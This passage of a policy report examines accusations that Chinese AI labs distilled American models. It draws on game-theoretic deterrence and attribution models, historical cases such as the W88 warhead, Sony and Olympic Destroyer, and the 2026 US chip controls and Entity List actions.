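The models also imply that a state should concentrate on the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. Alibaba, with shareholders around the world, probably has more to lose from retaliation than a private laboratory that has already lost access to American chips.

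The model's results on the choice of punishment apply less well here. Adding a harsher punishment to the defender's options always improves deterrence in the model, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use the milder one when it is unsure who attacked. This would favor threatening full financial sanctions over minor penalties. But the attackers in the model cannot hit back after the defender retaliates, and China has promised countermeasures against sanctions. A harsher punishment might therefore deter more distillation and still leave the United States worse off.

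### The blame game

Even a victim who knows the culprit may have good reason to say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas et al., 2017) models this choice with two players, an attacker and a victim. The attacker is "vulnerable" if public blame or a counterattack would hurt it, and the victim is "knowledgeable" if it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

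If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains *g* and the attacker loses *l*. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses by making a threat it cannot carry out. The victim also loses by staying silent, for example through public anger, and the size of both losses depends on what it knows. A knowledgeable victim loses more by staying silent because people expect it to act, but less by making a futile accusation because it has better evidence.

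A victim that is not knowledgeable should assign blame when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of futile blame and *n* the cost of silence. (The paper's conclusion gives a different formula, which does not follow from the payoffs.) This threshold has the same form as the one for a government that fears looking weak, and with *g* at 4, *C* at 6 and *n* at 2 it is also 0.4. In the break-even rule, however, the probability is the chance that the accused is guilty, while here it is the chance that blame would hurt the attacker, so a government could be certain who attacked it and still do better to say nothing.

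Tolerating an attack is rational in two situations:

- The victim knows that the attacker is invulnerable, and a futile accusation would cost more than silence.
- The victim does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, and the probability is below the threshold.

Edwards and colleagues think the first situation explains why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility it was building. Syria probably knew who had done it, but could not respond effectively and would have looked weak. Edwards and colleagues give the same explanation for why Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing captain. Public anger can change the calculation by making silence more damaging. Edwards and colleagues suggest that this is why the United States blamed Russia in 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee,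 although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

The attacker compares its gain from the attack, *G*, with its loss if blamed, *l*. An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable one that expects blame attacks only if *G* is greater than *l*. If the victim is too unsure to assign blame without knowing more, a vulnerable attacker holds back only if the chance that the victim is knowledgeable exceeds *G*/*l*. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 5, that chance would have to be above 40%.

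Edwards and colleagues conclude that improving attribution rarely helps a victim in this game. To deter an attacker, the victim has to reduce the attacker's gain from the attack or increase the harm it suffers from being blamed. They add that conflict can become more likely when players differ greatly in their ability to attribute attacks, because a player that expects attacks it cannot trace may strike first.

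Some Chinese laboratories are more vulnerable to American blame than others. Moonshot was about to seek new investment when Kratsios accused it, so the accusation could hurt it by frightening investors. The agencies accused Z.AI and other companies in September 2026, although the company behind Z.AI was already on the Entity List. That listing was for military work, so the case doesn't show whether listing deters distillation, but it suggests that a company that has already lost access to American suppliers has less to fear from further blame.

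The game also covers acts by a third party. When Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, responsible. Edwards and colleagues say the model predicts that Hamas would try to restrain the group if it had more to lose from Israeli retaliation than to gain from the attacks, and that Hamas usually did so. An American government could likewise hold Beijing responsible for Chinese laboratories. This would work only if Beijing expected to avoid sanctions by restraining them and could find out what they were doing. Distillation through foreign resellers is much easier to hide than rocket fire.

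### Where distillation departs from the models

Baliga et al. and Edwards et al. treat an attack as a single event. But a distillation campaign consists of millions of questions, none of which does measurable harm on its own, and the distiller chooses how many to ask. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models this choice. In it, a competitor buys answers from an established provider and trains a cheaper model on them. Each additional answer improves the competitor's model less than the one before but raises the chance that the provider notices. A regulator fines the competitors it catches and removes them from the market.

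Sen and colleagues prove that a large enough but finite fine stops distillation completely, but the fine may have to be enormous. In a simple version of the model, it must be at least the revenue that the whole market would bring at the provider's price, divided by the chance of detecting the smallest possible amount of distillation. If that revenue is $1 billion and the chance is one in a thousand, the fine must be at least $1 trillion. Tolerating some distillation allows a much smaller fine. With one plausible pattern of detection, tolerating twice as much roughly halves the fine. Stopping all distillation also hurts customers, because the provider can charge more without the competitor.

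In this model, the regulator never fines an innocent company, so the model cannot be used to determine how large a fine should be when evidence is unreliable. The break-even rule suggests a limit on the fine. A fine that would ruin a guilty company would also ruin an innocent one, so raising it may increase *c* as well as *b*.

Uncertain punishment can still deter. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a model of a coalition that decides whether to retaliate, gives the attacker's expected payoff as (1 − *R*) × *B* − *R* × *C*, where *R* is the probability of retaliation, *B* the gain from an unpunished attack and *C* the loss from retaliation. The attacker should hold back once *R* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *C*). A chance of punishment above 20% would therefore deter a laboratory that would gain 1 and risk losing 4, provided it did not expect the same punishment for doing nothing.

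A provider can also reduce the gain from distillation without identifying anyone. Sen and colleagues suggest that the provider release its own smaller, cheaper model, made from its original training data. In their formal model, this can always drive the distilling competitor out of the market, and it is profitable if the revenue won from the competitor exceeds the cost of release. The threat of release alone can persuade future competitors to distil less. Providers can also change their answers so that a student model learns less from them, but *The Distillation Game* found that such defences leaked substantially more when the student could choose which answers to emphasise.

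In both models of attribution, the player that sees the evidence also decides on the punishment and bears the consequences of mistakes. In distillation cases, companies hold the logs, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically, as the Stimson Center (2025) notes of cyberattacks. A company has little to lose if the government punishes an innocent competitor. If it gains 5 when a guilty rival is punished and loses only 1 when an innocent one is, it benefits from making an accusation whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 0.17, while the government's threshold for punishment may be 0.6. A government that hears only that a company has "high confidence" cannot tell whether the evidence would meet the government's own standard.

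*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) builds on the model of Baliga and colleagues. A defender faces one attacker and can make unverifiable claims about its power to retaliate, with no direct penalty for lying. The defender is never completely honest in equilibrium, because it would always claim to be strong if the attacker believed everything it said. Partly informative claims can still deter the attacker. Similarly, a company would have reason to overstate what its logs show if officials always believed it.

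*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, a 2022 journal article, finds that a defender can sometimes gain by using its claims to invite more attacks. When attacks are more common, the defender is less likely to punish an innocent party, and it can draw attacks when it is strongest. This probably has little bearing on distillation, because providers are unlikely to want more of it just to make their accusations more often right.

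**Unknown suspects.** Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender knows every possible attacker. In a distillation case, a data seller or a laboratory that nobody has considered may have collected the model's answers. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026), a general model of when to strike a rival, shows that an argument for any course of action that ignores unobserved actors can fail once there is an even chance that one of them will act.

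**When the accused can retaliate.** Baliga and colleagues leave for future work a game in which every player can both attack and defend itself. They suggest that poor attribution might limit escalation in such a game, because a country attacked by mistake may not respond if it cannot tell who attacked it. Sanctions don't offer this protection, because Washington announces them under its own name. If it punishes China for something a reseller did, Beijing will know whom to retaliate against.

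## What earlier attribution disputes show

In the formal models, the accuser sees the evidence once and then decides. In real disputes, more evidence emerges after the decision, sometimes for decades, so older cases can show which early judgements lasted. The four cases, one about nuclear secrets and three about hacking, are well documented partly because someone made a mistake or disputed the attribution, so they can't be used to estimate how often attributions are wrong.

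### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 intruders broke into computers at American air force, navy and marine bases. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise, and the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute, has collected records of it. The intruders got into at least 11 Defense Department systems through a flaw in the Solaris operating system. They reached no classified systems, but CIA director George Tenet later told senators that they had entered the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military uses to deploy its forces.

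The intrusions came as the United States was sending some 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf, after Iraq had expelled American weapons inspectors. Investigators then found that some of the intruders' traffic had passed through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. Officials had to decide quickly whether they faced ordinary hackers or an Iraqi attack, according to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a Pentagon news story (Kozaryn, 1998). John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen.

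After about three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenebaum, who was guiding them. FBI agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February and seized their computers, according to Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998). According to the IT Law Wiki, the two Californians pleaded guilty, and Tenebaum was arrested and indicted.

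The timing, targets and route of the intrusions were weaker evidence of Iraqi involvement than they seemed. Hackers regularly tried to break into Pentagon computers, so an intrusion was likely to coincide with any crisis. A teenager looking for an impressive target might choose the same bases as an Iraqi officer. The Emirates provider was only a relay, like the resellers through which a laboratory reaches an American model. Investigators also saw activity in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, but the Emirates stood out because officials were already thinking about Iraq.

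The mistake did little harm because the government did not act on it. At least one newspaper report suggested Iraq might be responsible, but officials made no public accusation that they would have had to defend or withdraw. The crisis eased on 23 February, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached an agreement with Iraq on inspections. In May President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, which formally established an FBI-based centre to coordinate investigations of such attacks.

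The evidence that settled the case came from searches of the suspects' homes, which were possible because the suspects lived in California and a friendly country. Investigators have no such access to a laboratory in Beijing.

### The W88 warhead and the Cox Report

The dispute most like the one over distillation concerned nuclear weapons. Between 1992 and 1996 China tested smaller thermonuclear warheads than it had built before. A small warhead can go on a mobile missile, which is hard to destroy, or several can fit on one missile. American analysts suspected that China had copied features of the W88, the most advanced American warhead, used on the navy's Trident submarine missiles.

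In 1995 a "walk-in", a stranger who volunteers material to an intelligence service, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W88, an American nuclear warhead. The document dated from 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for American lawmakers last updated in 2006. Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in, but it was unclear why China would reveal its own spying. It might have wanted to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, build up the walk-in as an agent, set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or frighten Chinese students there into coming home. It might also have made a mistake, or a rival of China could have planted the material.

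A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox unanimously approved a classified report in December 1998 and released a declassified version, usually called the Cox Report, on 25 May 1999. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and now had design information "on a par with our own". It wrote that China had used stolen technology to leap "in a handful of years" from the strategic nuclear capabilities of the 1950s to modern designs.

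The intelligence agencies had already reached a more cautious conclusion. On 21 April the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) gave the main findings of a team that included weapons designers from the three American nuclear laboratories. The team concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. But China had also learned from foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified American documents and its own research, and the team wrote that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined". It saw no sign that China had yet modernised the weapons it had deployed. A panel of outside experts led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

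The team also explained that espionage had helped China "focus successfully down critical paths and avoid less promising approaches". That kind of help is real but nearly impossible to measure, because nobody can observe the dead ends that Chinese designers would otherwise have explored. Even with access to secret intelligence and to people who knew American warheads in detail, the team could not determine how much espionage had contributed. American agencies made a stronger claim about a newer technology when they called distillation "the critical core" of Chinese AI development.

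### What the critics could and could not check

In December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues challenged the Cox Committee's claims one by one in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University. W. K. H. Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on warheads. He thought the committee should have answered three questions: what China had obtained beyond public knowledge, whether it could use the information without nuclear tests, and how much the resulting weapons would matter to American security.

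On the first, he found no evidence in the public report beyond the walk-in's document. On the second, he argued that no country would deploy a warhead based entirely on stolen information, and that fielding a new design without tests was extremely difficult, if not impossible. China had stopped testing in July 1996. On the third, he noted that China had about twenty missiles able to reach the United States, while the United States had thousands of warheads. Smaller warheads would mainly help China build mobile missiles, which he thought might make a crisis more stable because China would have less reason to fear losing its weapons in a first strike.

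Nicholas Rostow, the Cox committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. The Stanford scholars had acknowledged that possibility. Without access to that information, outsiders could neither confirm nor refute those findings.

Criticism from Norman Dicks and John Spratt, Democratic members of the committee, was harder to dismiss because both had taken part in the investigation and voted for the report. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, they said it relied too much on worst-case scenarios. Spratt said it contained statements that "will not bear scrutiny" and that the committee had not removed or corrected all of them after he objected.

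In June 1999 a presidential advisory board chaired by former senator Warren Rudman endorsed the intelligence agencies' assessment, rejecting both the view that China had obtained very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. The board had reviewed more than 700 documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, objected that the Cox committee had also treated government, military and commercial activity in China as directed by a handful of party leaders. The committee took party membership as proof of control, although party members who run rival ministries often fight over policy. It also cited a Chinese slogan about combining military and civilian production as evidence that the whole economy served the armed forces, but Johnston found that the policy behind it applied to state-owned military factories, which employed about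 7% of workers in state industry. American officials who infer from the policy of military-civil fusion that Beijing directs a private AI laboratory make a similar leap, though the newer policy is meant to reach much further into civilian industry.

China denied the theft on 15 July 1999. It said it had mastered miniaturisation and the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, through its own efforts. The statement also publicly confirmed that China had the neutron bomb. Like Moonshot's explanation of Kimi K3, China's account of its own work was plausible but did not rule out that it had also drawn on someone else's.

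### A dispute that never closed

Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, argued in a book manuscript that China had made its important advances without espionage. Chinese scientists had told him that they began work on small warheads in the 1970s but did not succeed until a test in September 1992. Press reports about the manuscript began in 2001, and in 2003 he was still suing the US government for permission to publish it.

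Newer evidence has changed the argument but not settled it. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Hui Zhang uses previously unanalysed Chinese-language sources to conclude that China can build smaller and lighter warheads than some had suggested. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) reports two of Zhang's examples. A warhead tested in 1992 weighed 210 kilograms, yielded 425 kilotons and was 80% as efficient as the W88. A smaller one, developed by 1996, weighed 95 kilograms and was 90% as efficient as the W76, an older Trident warhead.

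Panofsky judged Chinese designs considerably less advanced than American ones by almost every measure. If Zhang is right, Panofsky underestimated them and the Cox committee judged their quality more accurately. The committee could still be wrong that espionage explains that quality, and Zhang largely denies that espionage brought significant benefits. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who favours new American nuclear tests, thinks the same figures suggest that China adapted the W88 and the W76.

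Similar performance cannot show whether a weapon's design was stolen or developed independently, because designers with the same purpose and physical limits may arrive at similar weapons. For the same reason, the similar scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable could not show that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable. More than 25 years after the Cox Report, experts know more about what China built but still disagree about how much theft contributed.

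### Wen Ho Lee and the wrong investigation

The American government also damaged its own investigation. In 1995 the Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, assembled a panel of warhead designers and intelligence analysts to study the Chinese advances. The Attorney General's Review Team's *The Predicate*, a heavily redacted chapter of a later Justice Department inquiry, reconstructs what happened to their findings:

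1. In September the panel summarised its judgement in nine carefully worded points. China had obtained some classified information, but its advances might have been its own work. The compromised information had also circulated widely among government offices and contractors.
2. The Energy Department's intelligence office sent the nine points to the CIA but not to the FBI.
3. On 31 October officials from that office briefed the FBI themselves. No weapons designer attended, and the officials misreported what the panel had concluded.
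4. In May 1996 the department gave the FBI a report that concentrated on Los Alamos, one of the three weapons laboratories. It named a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, and his wife, Sylvia, as "the most logical suspects".

The FBI did not question this account until December 1998. The review team concluded that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime". It should have been looking for the specific documents that had leaked, which people at many sites could have seen.

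The case became public in early 1999, and the laboratory fired Lee on 8 March. The day before, FBI agents had questioned him without a lawyer, told him he had failed a lie-detector test and mentioned electrocution. The examiners had originally told Lee that he passed, as prosecutors later conceded in court, but the review team thought the examiners had misread the results.

In December 1999 prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail without bail, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. The government dropped the rest, and the judge apologised to him.

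Lee's treatment was wrong, but he had broken security rules by copying computer codes used to simulate nuclear explosions onto an unprotected system and onto tapes. He said he made the copies as a backup. The government had not formally classified the files at the time, but the Attorney General's Review Team described some of them as among the country's "most prized" nuclear secrets and criticised the FBI for failing to search his computer files years earlier. The team also rejected the allegation that racial bias had led officials to Lee, who was born in Taiwan. Others still worried about bias, and in July 2000 the Senate passed a resolution condemning prejudice against people of Asian and Pacific Island ancestry.

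The crucial mistake happened when officials who were more certain than the panel of designers passed on its findings. The review team wrote that the findings themselves had "survived the test of time". Evidence of distillation similarly passes from a company's engineers to its managers, then to intelligence agencies and finally to politicians, and each of them may drop a qualification without intending to lie.

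### What the accusation cost

Congress held 53 hearings on the affair. It created a new agency within the Energy Department to run the nuclear weapons programme and restricted visits to the laboratories by people from countries on a sensitive list. Neither step punished China directly or depended on how much the theft had helped China.

China responded to the theft allegations by withdrawing from a programme that served both countries' interests. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been working together on protecting nuclear materials and verifying a test ban. In February 1999, after the first of the Cox committee's conclusions became public, Chinese agencies told the Americans that work connected with the test ban would have to wait. They later cancelled other activities, which ended the programme. According to Johnston and colleagues, none of the planned discussions came close to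 information that could help Chinese weapons designers.

The theft claims also became part of the debate over the test-ban treaty. Two senators, Byron Dorgan and Arlen Specter, argued that the treaty was a good defence against espionage, because China could do little with stolen designs it could not test. In October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace crippled the network of Sony Pictures. They stole company and personal data, erased files and disabled thousands of computers. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

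On 19 December 2014, the FBI issued a statement blaming the North Korean government, as the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2014) reported.

 In the statement, which stands in the archive as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three grounds:

- The malware shared lines of code, encryption methods and ways of deleting data with earlier malware that the FBI attributed to North Korea.
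- Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with addresses belonging to known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies.

The FBI added that it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources. All three published grounds compared the attack with earlier ones that the government had already blamed on North Korea. A mistake about those attacks would have carried over to this one, and hackers also share code and servers.

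Some security researchers doubted that North Korea was behind the attack. According to press reports collected by the blog Rogers Park Bench (2014), Sam Glines, chief executive of the security company Norse, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible. Norse pointed to disgruntled employees who had worked in stages from as early as July, and suggested that North Korea had only praised the attack once it became known. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the United States declined.

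President Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals on 2 January 2015, two weeks after the FBI's statement. Officials did not claim that the ten had taken part in the hack. A few days later the FBI director, James Comey, said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses.

Stronger evidence became public in September 2018, when the Justice Department unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Investigators had traced email and social-media accounts used in the Sony attack, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Those accounts shared devices and addresses with accounts Park used under his own name. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) names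 two more North Koreans whom the American authorities have since charged, Kim Il and Jon Chang Hyok. No court has tried any of the three, but the published evidence is far more specific than anything the FBI offered in 2014, and it supports the original attribution.

The doubters were therefore probably wrong about the culprit, but they had reason to find the first public evidence thin. The government took almost four years to publish stronger evidence.

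### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malicious software hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. It knocked out the wireless network and the official website and stopped some spectators from printing their tickets. Technicians restored the systems overnight. Researchers at the American technology company Cisco named the software Olympic Destroyer.

Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained clues pointing to several countries. Part of its file-deletion code resembled that of Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Other fragments resembled tools used by Chinese groups, and some of its methods resembled those of NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russia. North Korea looked like a natural suspect,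 although its leader's sister was attending the ceremony as part of a thaw with the South.

The strongest clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was forged. Programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a hidden block of data, the "Rich header", that records which versions of the tools the programmer used. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that Olympic Destroyer's header exactly matched one from a Lazarus program and no other file in their collection. But they also found that the header listed a tool from the late 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released that tool. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program into Olympic Destroyer.

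Exposing the forgery removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but did not identify the real attacker. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American company FireEye, studied the malicious documents that the hackers had sent before the attack. He traced the hackers' network infrastructure to an internet domain that had been used against American state election boards in 2016. That trail led to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

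Two weeks after the Olympic cyberattack, American officials told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had tried to frame North Korea. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers with the attack, NotPetya and other operations. Russia, whose team had been banned from competing under its own flag because of doping, denied involvement.

The forger imitated a group that people were ready to blame, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model predicts. The forger also chose a trace that was easy to copy. Anyone can paste a few bytes into a file, but habits and infrastructure built up over years of operations are harder to conceal. The Chinese officials who called Volt Typhoon's link to China an invention identified no forged trace of this kind.

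Some of the evidence in distillation cases would also be easy to forge. Anthropic matched suspicious accounts to the public profiles of Moonshot staff, for example, and a rival could copy details from such profiles. A forger would have to pay for millions of exchanges to make the deception convincing, and nobody has produced evidence that this happened. Analysts could still apply Kaspersky's method and check whether the obvious clue agrees with details that a forger would probably not have thought of.

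### Comparing the four cases

The table dates each public attribution and response from the attack, or for the W88 from the walk-in's document of 1995.

| Case | Public attribution | Response | Was there an error? | Who could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | About 3 weeks | Arrests; new policy after 3 months | Yes, an early suspicion of Iraq that officials did not act on | Investigators, then the courts |
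| W88 | About 4 years | Lee's dismissal and new laws within months of publicity | Yes, over the suspect and probably over the theft's importance | Only people with access to secret evidence |
| Sony | 25 days | Sanctions after 39 days | None found | Researchers had the malware; most other evidence stayed secret until 2018 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 15 days through the press; 32 months officially | Criminal charges after 32 months | Yes, planted clues misled some early analysis | Any security company with the malware |

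The speed of an attribution does not show whether it is correct. The FBI took less than four weeks to name North Korea and was probably right, while the W88 investigators had almost four years and pursued the wrong crime. They went wrong because the people who understood the evidence were absent when others explained it to the FBI.

In the three hacking cases, the deciding evidence was also of a different kind from the evidence that first raised suspicion. Seized computers replaced network routes in Solar Sunrise, personal online accounts supplemented similarities in code after the Sony hack, and infrastructure from earlier operations outweighed the planted header in Olympic Destroyer. More of the original evidence would have added little. This suggests that a provider that has found a million suspicious queries would learn more about distillation from a well-designed provenance test or an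 insider's account than from another million queries.

Many attributions have not needed such a reversal. In December 2020 FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malware in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included government agencies. Rani and colleagues describe how several security companies pooled what they knew. The code, the attackers' patience inside the networks, their servers and their choice of targets matched APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence. In April 2021 the American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions. Russia denied it, but no serious rival explanation has emerged.

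Successful attributions attract less study than mistakes do, which makes attribution look less reliable than it is. Undetected mistakes make it look more reliable. The error in Solar Sunrise came to light because investigators caught the culprits, and the error in Olympic Destroyer because many companies had a copy of the malware. If a provider wrongly blamed a laboratory for distillation, the evidence that could expose the mistake would be in the two companies' private records.

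## How far the disputes have escalated, and how they could go further

The older disputes over warheads and hacking ended in dismissals, sanctions and criminal charges. By early December 2026 the dispute over AI models had not gone beyond economic penalties either, and the American government had justified the most damaging penalties on grounds other than theft.

| 2026 | American step | Stated reason | Chinese response |
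|---|---|---|---|
| June | Reuters reveals a hold on listing DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | Avoiding friction with Beijing | Foreign ministry objects to the Entity List in general |
| July | Threats of sanctions and Entity List designations | Alleged distillation | "All necessary measures" if China suffers substantive harm |
| September | Advisory naming six companies | Alleged distillation | "Resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext |
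| October | Sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up and four other entities | Theft of Google's trade secrets | Unspecified "necessary measures" |
| 19 November | New licence rule for advanced chips | Remote access to chips, and diversion | Countermeasures if Washington persists |
| 24 November | Seven Southeast Asian firms join the Entity List | Risk of chip diversion | Alibaba, which owns one of them, promises legal action |

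Only the October sanctions penalised anyone for theft. They concerned copied documents, and a jury had already convicted Ding of stealing them.

### Why the Commerce Department held back

In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listings. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration feared escalating tensions with Beijing. The committee decided before Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026. American complaints about DeepSeek included its support for China's military and intelligence operations.

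Russian state outlet Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report, *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), adds that at least 75 of the companies make advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, had reportedly tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese firms. The list had gained no new names since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. In *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese expert told Global Times that the hold, if true, was "a positive signal" for relations.

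Officials had thus already judged these companies to be security risks and still decided that the drawbacks of acting were too great. But the approvals remain in place, so a different official, or the same one under more pressure from Congress, could publish more than 100 listings at once.

China had shown the previous autumn how damaging a countermeasure could be. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. By contrast, when China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over distillation in 2026, it named no specific measure and made its threats conditional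 on Washington acting first.

The American threats of July were also conditional. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". He reserved sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, which left his government to decide what counted as theft. An Entity List designation could have severely restricted Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, as one had restricted the telecommunications company Huawei from 2019.

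### The November chip controls

Chinese developers can use American chips without importing them by renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States. The bureau chose those five countries because it sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to buyers whom the rules exclude.

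The bureau's summary says the rule is meant to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. Neither the summary nor the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions distillation. The press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The Treasury's role is one reason to suspect that the theft claims had some influence, because its secretary had been threatening Chinese developers over distillation since July. Michael Kratsios also alleged, in his July post accusing Moonshot, that the company used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

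But the policy is older than the accusations. The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The bureau has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to consider them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the November rule to worldwide attention to chip diversion and expected close scrutiny from Congress. The theft claims may have made the rule easier to justify, but officials had sufficient reasons for it without them.

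The Entity List additions followed within days. Six of the seven companies are linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing firm. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's stated reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the department did not say any diversion had occurred. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied diverting restricted chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

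Alibaba's denial and the department's reason can both be true, because a company that has never diverted a chip may still pose a risk of doing so. Officials can easily meet a standard based on future risk, while a company can almost never prove that it poses no such risk. Alibaba has also been accused of the largest known distillation campaign against Claude, so Chinese officials may suspect that Washington was really punishing it for distillation. The published reasons neither support that suspicion nor rule it out.

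### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had planned to release it that month. One of them blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

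The delay at Z.AI is some of the first evidence of what happens to a Chinese developer when distillation becomes harder. If the anonymous account is right, Z.AI depended on answers from American models more than sceptics such as the blogger Beren supposed. But one delay is weak evidence. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion weights, four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on, and a project that large can run late for many reasons. People close to a company may also prefer to blame its competitors. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which uses the existing 750-billion-weight design and, according to the company, performs as well as models of two to three trillion weights. Moonshot's forecast concerns only chips, so it is not evidence about distillation.

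The chip rule has also drawn in countries that were not part of the dispute, which HCSS calls horizontal escalation. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to the listed firms. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion.

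The safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic make their models' answers harder to collect for distillation. They slow anyone who tries it, and they don't require a finding against a company or a state.

### A cycle of controls and accusations

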